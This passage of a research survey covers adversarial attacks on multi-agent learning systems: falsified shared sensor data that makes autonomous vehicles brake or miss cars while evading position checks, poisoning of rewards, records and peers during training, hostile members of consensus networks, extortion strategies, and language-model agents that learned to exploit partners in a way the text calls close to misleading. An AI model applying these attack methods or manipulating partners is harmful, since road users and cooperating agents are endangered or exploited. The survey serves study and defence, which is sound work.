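*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, May 2026) describes an attack that instead slightly shifts where real objects appear to be. It aims to move a nearby vehicle in the victim's view by up to half a metre per frame, so the false box still mostly overlaps the true one. The same check of free and occupied space caught only 5% to 13% of these attacks. To outweigh the honest vehicles' features, the adversary had to multiply its own by as much as three. The message therefore changed a lot at that spot, but the vehicle's apparent position changed little, which is what matters for a defence that checks positions.

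Their work also qualifies the earlier finding about transfer. Cars from different manufacturers may run different networks, and they can fuse features only if an extra layer translates those features into a common format. The layer also translates the adversary's features. An attack trained on one network moved the box accurately in 87.5% of cases when the victim used another network behind such a layer.

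### From a false object to a bad decision

A vehicle's software tracks each detected object over several frames, predicts where it will go, and then plans a path. An error in shared perception leads to a bad decision only if it persists through these steps and changes the plan.

Many errors in shared sensor data don't change what a vehicle does. A false object that flickers for one frame may never affect a track, and an object several lanes away usually has no effect on the plan. False objects are often easiest to hide where they matter least. Zhang, Zhang and Mao doubt that attacks hidden in blind spots cause much danger, because in a typical example the nearest false object was more than 20 metres from the victim. The results of Tao and colleagues point to the same trade-off. When they widened the zone in which their attack could place false objects from 15 to 50 metres, the defence stopped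 14.8% of attacks, down from 40.2%.

Small position errors close to the victim can grow into large prediction errors. If a car in the next lane appears to drift half a metre sideways in 0.2 seconds, its apparent sideways speed is 2.5 metres per second. Software that extended that motion for two seconds would expect the car to move 5 metres, well into the victim's lane. Real trackers smooth out some of this apparent motion. In the simulated tests of the May 2026 attack, shifts of half a metre per frame over three frames led to a tracking error of about 1.4 metres and a typical prediction error of 3 to 5 metres.

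Tests differ on how often this would change the victim's driving. When the attacker had full access to the victim's prediction software, the attack made another vehicle seem about to come within 3 metres of the victim in 25% to 46% of simulated scenarios. On data recorded by real vehicles, the figure was 11%. The victim could not react in either test.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao therefore also ran a driving simulator in which the victim's actions affected what happened next. The victim braked for no reason on 9 of 12 clear roads, losing about half its speed within a second on average. When the attack made a stopped vehicle in the victim's lane appear to be outside it, the victim braked late in 4 of 10 cases. But the adversary was the only other vehicle sharing data, so no honest vehicle could contradict its false data.

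Of these three vehicle studies, the 2023 one by Zhang, Jin and colleagues came closest to a road test. They drove three sensor-equipped cars around MCity, a mock town for testing vehicles, and recorded eight scenarios. They then added the false data to the recordings and ran Baidu's Apollo driving software on the result, so no car on the track was driving on false data. In one scenario, a car turning right stopped for a vehicle that wasn't there. In another, the attack hid an approaching car while the victim merged into its lane. The car reappeared in the last five frames, too late for the victim to react, and Apollo reported a collision.

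*When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025), a study of vehicles that share data with each other and with roadside equipment, found that more errors in shared perception may lead to more driving violations, even without an adversary.

The attack experiments measured the effect on one victim, but the joint decision also depends on the data that nearby vehicles receive. An adversary can send false data to one car and accurate data to the rest. The car behind the victim then has no data indicating that the victim will brake on a clear road, and may hit it. If every car receives the same false obstacle, they may all slow down together and lose only time, like the crate-pushing robots when both turn around.

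## Attacks on shared beliefs, group averages and perceived payoffs

Teams of learning agents often need millions of practice games before they cooperate well. Some methods speed this up by giving the agents extra information, such as a common estimate of what each of them knows or an average of what the group is doing. Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, argued that this information also gives an adversary something new to attack. They call the danger obfuscation, in which the adversary obscures the information agents use to understand one another, and cooperation fails even though every agent is still trying to cooperate.

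Fujimoto and Pedersen's working draft discusses three ideas inspired by human social intelligence: public beliefs, mean-field learning and sequential social dilemmas. They ran an experiment only on public beliefs, but other researchers have since tested attacks that come close to targeting the other two.

### Public beliefs

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a few short hints. Good players also draw conclusions from a partner's choice of hint. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) trains agents to draw such conclusions with a public belief, a set of probabilities for everything hidden from at least one player. Each agent calculates this belief separately, using only information that all players can see. They all do the same calculation, so they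 get the same result without exchanging it.

Before each turn, the agents' shared program picks a rule ρ that assigns an action to every private observation the acting agent might have. All the agents know the rule, but only the acting agent knows its observation f. When it takes action u, everyone updates the public belief B by Bayes' rule:

B′(f) = P(u | f, ρ) · B(f) / Σ P(u | g, ρ) · B(g),

where the sum runs over all possible observations g. In two-player Hanabi, these agents averaged 24.17 points out of 25, about nine more than the best earlier learning agents. Their beliefs were 40% less uncertain about the hidden cards than beliefs based only on what the hints literally said.

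A small example shows what happens if an adversary changes the belief. Suppose player 1 holds either apples or bread, and the public belief gives apples a probability of 0.6. Player 1 says "one" 90% of the time when it has apples and 20% of the time when it has bread. After player 2 hears "one", the probability of apples should be

0.9 · 0.6 / (0.9 · 0.6 + 0.2 · 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 0.87.

If an adversary had first lowered player 2's belief in apples from 0.6 to 0.3, the updated belief would be 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66, and player 2 would still guess apples. If the adversary had lowered it to 0.1, the updated belief would be 0.09 / 0.27 ≈ 0.33, and player 2 would guess bread. Lowering it to exactly 0 would be worse, because under Bayes' rule no later evidence could raise it.

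Foerster and colleagues' rules are stricter than this one because they assign a single action to each observation, so a clear message can correct a false belief. If player 1 always says "one" for apples and "two" for bread, hearing "one" rules out bread, however likely player 2 had thought it was, as long as player 2 gave apples some chance.

But the program also uses the belief to choose the rule. If an adversary changes only player 2's copy, player 2 may get a different rule, in which "one" means bread. Player 1 then says "one" for apples, and player 2 becomes certain of bread. If the adversary changes every copy in the same way, the players still agree on what the words mean, but the rule may be poor. For instance, if the changed belief gives bread no chance, the program may choose a rule with no word for it.

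### The Trade Comm experiment

Fujimoto and Pedersen tested their argument on Trade Comm, a game from *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues, 2021). Each of two players receives one of 12 items at random. Player 1 says one of 12 words, player 2 replies with one of the same 12, and each then privately requests one of the 144 possible trades. Both get a reward of 1 if their requests match each other and the items they hold, and 0 otherwise.

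Players who ignore each other's words can do no better than to always request the same trade, which succeeds once in 144 games. Players who assign a different word to each item can succeed every time, but doing so uses every available word. If player 1 used one word for two items, player 2 would have to guess between them, and the best possible success rate would fall to 11 in 12.

Sokota and colleagues' method, cooperative approximate policy iteration (CAPI), uses public beliefs. At each turn, it proposes many sets of rules for the players. It scores each set by adding the expected immediate reward to a network's estimate of the resulting belief's value, then trains the agents to favour the highest-scoring set. CAPI found a perfect strategy in 30 of 32 runs of 2,000 training episodes each. Five other methods never found one, even with up to 100 million episodes.

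Fujimoto and Pedersen trained CAPI agents while altering their beliefs with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), using perturbation budgets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They repeated the training with five random seeds. The attacks made it harder for the agents to reach the best possible return. The draft shows the attacked agents' results only as graphs, without exact figures for the loss at each budget.

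These changes are very large for values between 0 and 1. The common image budget of 8/255 is about 0.03 on the same scale, so even the smallest attack was nearly ten times as large. CAPI represents a belief partly by the probability that a player holding each item would have acted as it did. Under a fixed rule, this probability is 1 for items that fit the player's words and 0 for the rest. A budget of 0.3 can change these values to 0.7 and 0.3, which a network could still learn to tell apart. A budget of 0.5 can make them equal, and 0.7 can reverse their order. At the two larger budgets, an attack on these values could therefore erase the information instead of exploiting a weakness in how the network processes it.

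Five runs is also a small sample, and CAPI sometimes falls slightly short of the optimum without an attack. If it reaches the optimum in 30 of every 32 unattacked runs, there is a 28% chance that at least one of five such runs will miss it. One failure in five attacked runs would therefore be weak evidence that the attack worked, but failures in most of them would be hard to attribute to chance.

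The attack was white-box and took place during training. It showed that false beliefs can keep agents from learning a good strategy, but it did not show that they would mislead a team that had already learned one. The game is also much smaller than Hanabi, which is too large for CAPI.

An adversary that can rewrite a belief inside an agent's software could probably rewrite its action too, which would be simpler. A more realistic adversary might change a piece of public information on its way to one agent. In Trade Comm, it would only need to swap one word. Once the players have a perfect strategy, every word stands for some item, so player 2 would request the wrong trade and have no way to notice the error. If there were more words than items, the players could leave some words unused, and player 2 would know something was wrong if it received one of them.

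### Group averages

A team of 100 agents with ten actions each has 10¹⁰⁰ joint actions, far too many for an agent to learn the value of each one. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by having each agent respond to the average action of its neighbours instead of each neighbour separately. For example, if three of an agent's four neighbours attack and one retreats, the average is 0.75 for attacking and 0.25 for retreating. The agent learns the value Q(s, a, ā) of its own action a, given the state s and this average ā.

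An adversary that wants to move the average has to work through the individual agents. If it shifts the contributions of n out of N agents by at most ε each, the average changes by

|ā′ − ā| = |δ₁ + … + δₙ| / N ≤ nε / N,

where δᵢ is the shift in agent i's contribution. With N = 100 and ε = 0.3, the average moves by at most 0.003 if the adversary reaches one agent, 0.03 if it reaches ten, and 0.3 if it reaches them all. Averaging therefore protects well against a few attackers but not at all against an attack on everyone.

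Averaging gives limited protection even against a few attackers. In Yang and colleagues' method, an agent averages over only its neighbours, so one attacker among four neighbours could move the average by 0.075. An adversary can avoid the dilution altogether by altering the average after an agent has calculated it. The formula also assumes a limit on each contribution. If 100 agents averaged their reported positions and one reported a position 1,000 metres from its true one, the average would move by 10 metres.

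Repeated averaging can give a single agent much more influence than averaging once. Suppose five agents each hold a number. In every round, four of them replace their number with the average of all five, while a hostile agent keeps its number at 1. If the four start at 0, they reach 0.2 after one round, 0.36 after two and 0.89 after ten, and keep getting closer to 1. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) simulates a fully connected network in which agents learn by averaging their estimates in this way. Every agent reached its target position when none was hostile, but when one was, only the hostile agent reached its target.

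Zhou and Liu (2022), in *RoMFAC*, attacked mean-field teams in two simulated tasks. In one, 64 agents fought 64 opponents, and in the other, 32 predators chased prey. The adversary altered the observations of some agents with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and a budget of 0.075:

| Agents attacked | Battle: win rate | Pursuit: average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 3,674 |
| 8 | 48% | 3,012 |
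| 16 | 24% | 2,356 |
| 32 | 0% | 1,089 |

In the pursuit task, the team lost about 80 points for each predator attacked, whether the adversary attacked eight or all 32, with no sign that the first few attacks did less damage. This doesn't contradict the formula, because a predator with false observations also hunts badly itself, which lowers the team's reward however little the average changes. To measure the effect of the average alone, an experiment would have to leave all observations accurate and alter only ā.

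Agents can learn to withstand this attack. After Zhou and Liu trained a battle team against it, the team still won 90% of its games when all 64 agents were under attack. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) extends a defence to mean-field methods.

A more recent test gives the adversary full control of some agents. In *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the formula that lets each agent have a different budget. The budget is the probability that the adversary's policy replaces the agent's own, so it equals 1 for an agent under full control. The largest expected change in any entry of the average action equals the average budget across the team. If the adversary fully controls 18 of 144 agents, for example, this maximum is 0.125.

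Li and colleagues also looked for the agents whose capture would do the most harm. Finding the worst group exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Training a new attack for every possible group would also take far too long. Instead, they trained a network to predict the harm from records of the team's normal play, and its predictions closely matched the results of actual attacks. The table shows average rewards in a battle with 144 agents on the team:

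| Agents captured | Chosen at random | Chosen with a learned selection method |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 731 | 505 |
| 36 | 250 | 86 |
| 72 | −1,809 | −2,838 |

In 17 of 18 tasks across three environments, their methods found more harmful groups than the alternatives did. In a smaller battle with 64 agents, those nearest the enemy mattered most, and capturing one mainly affected teammates in the same row. A group average gives every agent equal weight even though the team depends on some more than others.

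The harm also grew faster than the change in the average. With randomly chosen agents, each additional capture between 18 and 36 lowered the team's reward by about 27 points, while each one between 36 and 72 lowered it by about 57. Part of this loss occurs because captured agents no longer fight for their team, not because of deception.

### Perceived payoffs

The third idea concerns agents whose interests overlap only in part. In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate, but each agent may have a reason to defect. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, define one by four conditions, using the same letters as in the stag hunt (R for joint cooperation, P for joint defection, T for defecting on a cooperator and S for cooperating alone):

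- R > P, so joint cooperation is better than joint defection.
- R > S, so joint cooperation is better than cooperating with a defector.
- 2R > T + S, so joint cooperation is better than taking turns to exploit each other.
- T > R or P > S. If T > R, an agent may defect out of greed, and if P > S, out of fear that the other will defect.

The stag hunt involves fear but no greed, while the prisoner's dilemma involves both. If the agents share a single reward, as in a Dec-POMDP, T and S are equal. R is then larger than T, which rules out greed but not fear.

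Real situations rarely offer a single choice between cooperating and defecting, so Leibo and colleagues applied these labels to whole policies. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. They classed policies that fired often as defecting and those that rarely fired as cooperating. The four payoffs are the long-term returns when agents following these policies play each other. A game is a sequential social dilemma if, starting from at least one of its states, these returns meet the conditions for a social dilemma. Agents learned to fire more when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer.

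Fujimoto and Pedersen proposed an attack that pushes agents from cooperative policies towards defecting ones. To do this, an adversary has to change something the agents use, such as their observations or the rewards they learn from. For instance, making apples look scarce might lead agents to fire more often if they had learned to adjust their behaviour to the supply. Changing the measure of aggression can't work, because researchers use it to label policies and the agents' behaviour doesn't depend on it.

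Small errors in perceived payoffs can make agents defect when both would earn more by cooperating. Suppose two agents each earn R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T = 2.8 and the cooperator earns S = 1.2. Cooperating is then better whatever the other agent does, since 3 is more than 2.8 and 1.2 is more than 1. Now suppose an adversary makes both agents overestimate T by 0.3 and underestimate S by 0.3. They perceive T as 3.1 and S as 0.9, so the game looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is better whatever the other agent does. The true payoffs haven't changed, but both agents defect and earn 1 each instead of 3.

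Making agents defect can be harder when they are still learning from the game. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers two agents that each receive 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does and 0.1 if neither does. The paper uses this game to prove that an adversary that can only replace the agents' actions cannot always get them to settle on joint defection.

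Takemoto (2024), in *Steering cooperation*, tested a related attack on a prisoner's dilemma in a network of 1,000 simulated players with about eight neighbours each. A player earns 1 from each neighbour if both cooperate, b if it defects on a cooperator (with b between 1 and 2), and nothing otherwise. This version involves greed but no fear, because P and S are both 0. Each link has a weight that multiplies the payoff it brings. Players don't calculate which choice is better. At each step, a player i picks a neighbour j and copies its choice with probability

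1 / (1 + exp[(Pᵢ − Pⱼ) / 0.1]),

where Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their total payoffs. Players therefore tend to copy neighbours that earn more than they do.

The attack resembles FGSM. At each step, it calculates whether raising or lowering each link's weight would favour defection, then changes every weight by the same small amount in that direction. For example, a cooperator with six cooperating neighbours earns 6, and a neighbouring defector that exploits five cooperators at b = 1.1 earns 5.5. The cooperator has a less than 1% chance of copying the defector. If an adversary lowers the weights of the cooperator's links from 1 to 0.9 and raises those of the defector's links to 1.1, the payoffs become 5.4 and 6.05. The chance of copying rises to more than 99% because the small changes add up, as they do in an image classifier.

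In randomly connected networks with b = 1.1, changing the weights by 0.1 cut the share of cooperators from nearly 100% to about 10%. Random changes of the same size had little effect. Takemoto also used the attack to promote cooperation. At b = 1.25, changes of 0.15 raised the share of cooperators from about 20% to nearly 100%.

These players copy their neighbours instead of learning from rewards, so the results don't show how a team trained by reinforcement learning would respond. The adversary also knows every player's current choice and can adjust every link at every step. The company that runs a social network might have that much control, for example by changing how often people see each other's posts, but an outsider probably would not. Takemoto also tried the attack on maps of real online social networks. It worked there too, but less well on AnyBeat, a sparse network, because the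 attack can change only existing links.

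## Manipulating partners while they learn

A trained agent often recovers once an attack stops, but an agent attacked during training may keep the bad habits it learned. Poisoning means corrupting the data, rewards or behaviour that a victim learns from. Some adversaries can falsify rewards directly, while others can only take part in training as the victim's partner. Some don't need to deceive the victim, because they make giving in more rewarding than resisting.

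### Corrupted rewards and actions

In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guanlin Liu and Lifeng Lai study an adversary that sits between several learning agents and their environment. The adversary can replace an agent's action before it reaches the environment and change the reward before it reaches the agent. Each agent has its own reward, between 0 and 1. The adversary wants all the agents to adopt a target policy that it has chosen.

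Two totals measure the attack. The loss is the number of times agents choose something other than the target action. The cost is the number of actions the adversary replaces plus the total size of its changes to rewards. The attack is efficient and successful if both totals are sublinear, meaning they grow more slowly than the number of steps T. For example, a total of √T is 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, so the average per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

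To keep its total interference sublinear, the adversary must almost always leave the agents alone when they choose the target action, so changing only actions can fail. In the paper's two-agent game, the target is joint defection, which gives each agent a reward of 0.1, the lowest possible. When an agent cooperates, the adversary can replace the agents' actions to choose the outcome. But every outcome gives each agent at least 0.1, so the adversary can't make cooperating look worse than defecting.

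Changing only rewards can also fail if the false rewards must stay between 0 and 1 to avoid notice, because the adversary cannot change where an action leads. Suppose the adversary wants the agent to stay where it is, whether in a poor area with a reward of 0.1 per step or a rich one with a reward of 1. Reporting a reward of 0 for the move from the poor area to the rich one does not make the rich area less attractive, so the adversary would have to falsify the rewards there as well. If some episodes start in the rich area, the total amount of falsification grows in proportion to T.

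Liu and Lai's mixed attack manipulates both actions and rewards. Whenever an agent picks an action other than the target action, the adversary substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. The agent ends up where the target action would have taken it, but without the reward, so it never gains by deviating.

This works on any learner with sublinear regret. Regret here is the gap between what an agent earned and what the best single policy would have earned in hindsight, given what the other agents did. Under the mixed attack, every deviation costs the agent at least R_min, the smallest average reward that the target policy pays any agent at any step, which must be above zero. An agent whose regret is at most 𝓡(T) can therefore deviate at most 𝓡(T)/R_min times. For m agents, this gives

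expected loss ≤ m · 𝓡(T) / R_min  and  expected cost ≤ 2m · 𝓡(T) / R_min.

The 2 appears because each deviation adds at most 1 for the action and 1 for the reward to the adversary's total. In the example above, R_min is 0.1, so if each agent's regret is at most √T, the two agents deviate at most 20,000 times in total over a million steps, or in at most 1% of their choices.

By this bound, an adversary needs to interfere less with good learners than with bad ones, because good learners deviate less from the target policy. The adversary needs to know that policy, but not the environment or the learning algorithm. If it doesn't know which policy would serve it best, it can explore for some episodes, overriding every action and reporting a reward of 1 whatever the agents do. For agents using a method called V-learning, Liu and Lai showed that exploring for K^(2/3) of K episodes keeps both the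 adversary's loss and the amount of interference on the order of K^(2/3). Out of a million episodes, the adversary would explore for 10,000.

An adversary this powerful gets the behaviour it wants from the first step, since it replaces any action that differs from it. As the agents learn, they keep behaving that way with less and less interference. Whether they would continue after the attack ends depends on the game. In the example, an agent that tried cooperating again would get 0.5 instead of 0.1, so the pair should recover quickly. In the stag hunt, an agent that returns to the stag alone gets a lower payoff, so the damage could last.

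A team with one shared reward might defend itself by having its agents compare the rewards they receive. When an agent deviates from the target action, it receives 0 while teammates that chose the target action receive their true reward, so the agents would notice the difference.

### Poisoned records

Some agents learn from a fixed set of recorded games instead of playing new ones, and an adversary may be able to edit the rewards in those records. In *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest edit that makes the adversary's target action dominant for every agent, meaning it is the agent's best choice whatever the others do. They assume little about the agents except that each will choose a dominant action if one exists.

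An adversary might instead attack each learner separately, with a method designed for single agents. Wu and colleagues use this game to show how that wastes effort:

| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: action 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Agent 1: action 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The adversary wants both agents to choose action 1. That action is already dominant for agent 1, since it gives a reward of 3 instead of 2 if agent 2 chooses action 1, and 1 instead of 0 if agent 2 chooses action 2. The same is true for agent 2, so the adversary doesn't need to change anything.

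A single-agent method ignores the partner's action and uses only the rewards for the agent's own action, which were 3 or 1 for action 1 and 2 or 0 for action 2. Suppose the records contain 20 games: one in which both agents chose action 1, one in which both chose action 2, and nine of each mixed pair. For each agent, action 1 then earned an average of (3 + 9·1)/10 = 1.2, and action 2 earned (9·2 + 0)/10 = 1.8. To make action 1 look better, the adversary would have to change each agent's rewards by more than 6 points in total. That is more than 12 points for the pair, for a result the adversary already had without changing any rewards.

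Making an action dominant can also require very large changes to the rewards, because the action has to be best against every combination of the partners' actions. With ten agents and two actions each, every agent faces 512 such combinations, and in the worst case the adversary must change the rewards for all of them. Each additional agent doubles that number. The records must also contain every joint action in every situation, or some learners will be impossible to steer. If the records are few and the agents allow for uncertainty, the adversary must make the target action better than the alternatives by a wider margin. An adversary that knew more about how its victims learn could aim for something weaker than dominance, and might need to change the rewards much less.

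### A peer that misbehaves during training

Many agents work out their own rewards from what happens around them, so an outsider cannot change those rewards. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023) studied an adversary that controls only the victim's peer. This peer influences what the victim learns, unlike an adversarial policy used against a victim that has finished training.

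The adversary faces a bilevel problem, which is one optimisation problem with another inside it:

minimise Cost(π₁, π₁⁰) over π₁, such that every policy within ε of the victim's best response to π₁ follows the target.

Here π₁ is the peer's policy during the attack and π₁⁰ is its normal policy. The cost measures how far the peer's action probabilities move from normal, since a smaller change is harder to notice. The inner problem models the victim's learning, and ε allows for a victim that stops slightly short of the best policy.

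In Mohammadi and colleagues' simplest example, the peer chooses *a* or *b*, and the victim chooses *a*, *b* or nothing. The victim earns 1 if it matches the peer, *r* if it does nothing, and 0 otherwise. Normally the peer always chooses *a*, so the victim learns to choose *a*. The adversary wants the victim to do nothing.

If the peer chooses a with probability q, the victim earns q on average from a, 1 − q from b, and r from doing nothing. Either q or 1 − q is always at least 0.5, so doing nothing can be better than both by a margin of ε only if

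r ≥ 0.5 + ε.

When r is exactly that value, the peer has to randomise evenly. When r = 0.6 and ε = 0.05, the smallest change that works is for the peer to choose a 55% of the time. When r = 0.4, the attack fails whatever the peer does. An adversary that could change rewards could avoid these limits by raising r to 1 + ε and leaving the peer's behaviour unchanged.

The victim correctly learns that this peer is unpredictable. That belief becomes false only when the peer returns to normal. If the victim has stopped learning by then, it keeps earning 0.6 by doing nothing when it could earn 1 by choosing a.

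Mohammadi and colleagues proved that deciding whether the attack is possible is NP-hard in general, although it is easy in a game with one decision. The peer's policy affects both the victim's reward in each state and how often the victim reaches that state, and the two effects multiply. A change that makes the target attractive in one state may send the victim more often into states where the target is unattractive.

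The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z". Mohammadi and colleagues translated each 3-SAT problem into an attack that is possible only if such an assignment exists. A method that could quickly decide whether each attack is possible would therefore also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

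This result offers victims little protection, because it concerns the hardest cases. The attacker's problem is easy if the peer's actions don't affect which state comes next and the victim keeps returning to every state. Mohammadi and colleagues based a search method on this case. It treats the frequency of each state as fixed, changes the peer's action probabilities by at most 0.01, recalculates the frequencies and repeats.

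They tested the search in two tasks. In a navigation task with nine states, the victim did best by moving in the same direction as its peer. The peer normally went left, and the adversary wanted the victim to go right. In the other task, the peer set the demand for goods in a warehouse that the victim managed, and the adversary wanted the victim to keep restocking to seven items. The search found attacks that changed the peer's behaviour much less than a fixed rule, such as always going right, did. The attacks had to change the peer's behaviour more when the adversary had less influence over the peer. They also had to change it more when the victim was a less exact optimiser, which is consistent with Liu and Lai's bound. In some settings the search found no solution.

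For larger tasks, Mohammadi and colleagues trained a neural network as the adversary, using a simulated victim that kept relearning. The real victims earned rewards for approaching a goal, and the adversary tried to make them stop short of it. When the training put enough weight on success, the adversary got newly trained victims closer to the target behaviour than simple rules did, usually with smaller changes to the peer. In the version where agents moved along a line, the peer could block the victim's way. It couldn't easily do this on a flat surface, so the researchers added a penalty to the victim's reward in that version, which means the result there depends partly on a reward adapted to the attack.

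### A member that refuses to average

An insider can steer a whole group by ignoring what the others have learned. In *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the agents are trained to maximise their average reward, but each keeps its own rewards private. Every agent estimates the team's average reward and the future value of each state. At each step, it adjusts these estimates using its own reward, sends them to its neighbours, and replaces them with a weighted average of its own estimates and those it receives. Information about everyone's rewards spreads through the network without any agent revealing its own.

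The hostile agent does all of this except the averaging, so its estimates settle on values that reflect only its own reward. The other agents' estimates then drift towards the hostile agent's, as in the earlier example of repeated averaging. As a result, the other agents choose policies that serve the hostile agent's reward, treating it as the team's. Figura and colleagues proved this for estimates that are weighted sums of features. One hostile agent is enough, however many honest ones there are, provided the network is connected on average over time.

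The same reasoning explains why only the hostile agent reached its target in their simulation, which used neural networks instead. Each of the five agents lost reward for being far from its own target cell and for colliding with others. The four other agents could affect the hostile agent's reward only by colliding with it, so the shared estimates gave them no reason to go to their own cells.

The attack is hard to detect because rewards are private, so no agent can check a neighbour's estimates against that neighbour's rewards. One remedy is for agents to drop the most extreme values before averaging. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021) looks for learning rules that withstand hostile members.

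### Extortion

The attacks so far leave the victim with a false belief about its rewards, its peer or its team, but extortion can succeed even against a partner that understands its situation perfectly. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered zero-determinant strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who uses one can enforce a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that such a strategy requires memory of only the previous round.

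Suppose each player earns 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects on a cooperator earns 4 and leaves the other with 0. The extortioner follows a simple rule. If its partner cooperated in the last round, it cooperates with probability 0.6, and otherwise it defects. The long-run payoffs per round are:

| Partner cooperates | Extortioner earns | Partner earns |
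|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Always | 3.4 | 1.8 |

In every row, the extortioner's gain over joint defection is three times its partner's:

extortioner's payoff − 1 = 3 · (partner's payoff − 1).

A partner that learns from its rewards will therefore drift towards full cooperation, where it earns 1.8. Together the pair earns 5.2, of which the extortioner takes nearly two-thirds. They would earn 6 if both always cooperated.

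The partner can know the payoffs and the extortioner's rule exactly, and cooperating is still its best choice as long as that rule stays fixed. It isn't deceived, so checking messages or sensor data would reveal nothing false. In a team with one shared reward, no loyal member could gain by extorting another, but an insider with a private goal could.

A partner can resist extortion by defecting until the extortioner treats it fairly. Both earn 1 in the meantime, which gives an extortioner that is also learning a reason to relent. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that unbending strategies can lead to fairness and cooperation. But people do not always hold out. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs in a laboratory. When the game was long enough and they knew their opponent was a program, extortionate programs earned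 more than generous ones. More than half of the extortioners ended with a higher average than mutual cooperation would have given them.

### Learning to shape a partner

An agent can also discover extortion by trial and error. This is easiest against a naive learner, which improves its policy as though its partner's policy were fixed. If the two policies have parameters φ₁ and φ₂, a naive learner with reward R₁ and step size α makes the update

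φ₁ ← φ₁ + α · ∇ R₁(φ₁, φ₂),

where the gradient is taken with respect to φ₁. In opponent shaping, an agent also considers how its behaviour will change what its partner learns. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces R₁(φ₁, φ₂) with R₁(φ₁, φ₂ + Δφ₂). Here Δφ₂ is the partner's expected next learning step, which itself depends on φ₁.

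LOLA looks only a few steps ahead and needs to know how its partner learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) avoids both limits by treating the partner's learning as a longer game. In each move of that game, the shaper chooses a policy for a whole episode, and the partner then updates its own policy. The shaper learns to maximise its total reward over many episodes. In the simplest games, there were 100 episodes and the shaper could see the partner's current policy. It found zero-determinant extortion against naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, and it also learned to exploit LOLA agents.

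Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (October 2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, ran the first such experiments with language models. Both players were copies of a small open model from the Gemma 2 family, and each answered with a single token that stood for its action. The ordinary learner retrained after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper retrained only after five episodes, and its prompt included a running count of all the outcomes so far, so it could observe the effects of its partner's learning. The table shows average rewards per round after training:

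| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper's payoff changed | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the extortion example. With those payoffs, a zero-determinant extortioner can earn at most about 3.67, because a partner left with less than 1 would do better to defect every time. The shaper's partner earned only 0.10, so it had failed to learn that always defecting would earn it more. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally stopped cooperating almost entirely. The partner kept acting as though cooperation were worthwhile,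 so the shaper's behavior was closer to misleading conduct than to pure extortion.

The same is true of matching pennies, in which the shaper wins a point if both players choose the same side of a coin and loses one otherwise. The partner could have broken even by choosing at random, but it became so predictable that the shaper won nearly every round.

Chicken is a better example of pressure without deception. Both players earn 2 if they swerve and −5 if they both drive straight. If only one swerves, it earns 1 and the other earns 3. With two ordinary learners, one always ended up swerving, but which one varied from run to run, so each averaged 2. Early in training, the shaper stopped swerving. Its partner then did best by always swerving, which earned it 1 instead of −5.

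Shaping helped both players in the stag hunt. Without a shaper, 90% of runs ended with both players hunting hare for 1 point each, whereas runs with a shaper consistently ended with both hunting the stag. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the prisoner's dilemma so that the shaper earned 6 instead of 3 from joint cooperation. The shaper then led its partner to cooperate, although the partner's payoffs still favoured defecting in any single round.

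Extra information alone did not produce these results. When one of two ordinary learners received counts of the outcomes within each episode, the results in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies did not change. In chicken, that learner earned 2.60 and its opponent 1.38, but the advantage came from the models' initial tendencies. With different labels for the opponent's actions, the better-informed learner earned only 1.00 and its opponent 3.00. The shaper still earned nearly the maximum against the opponent with the new labels.

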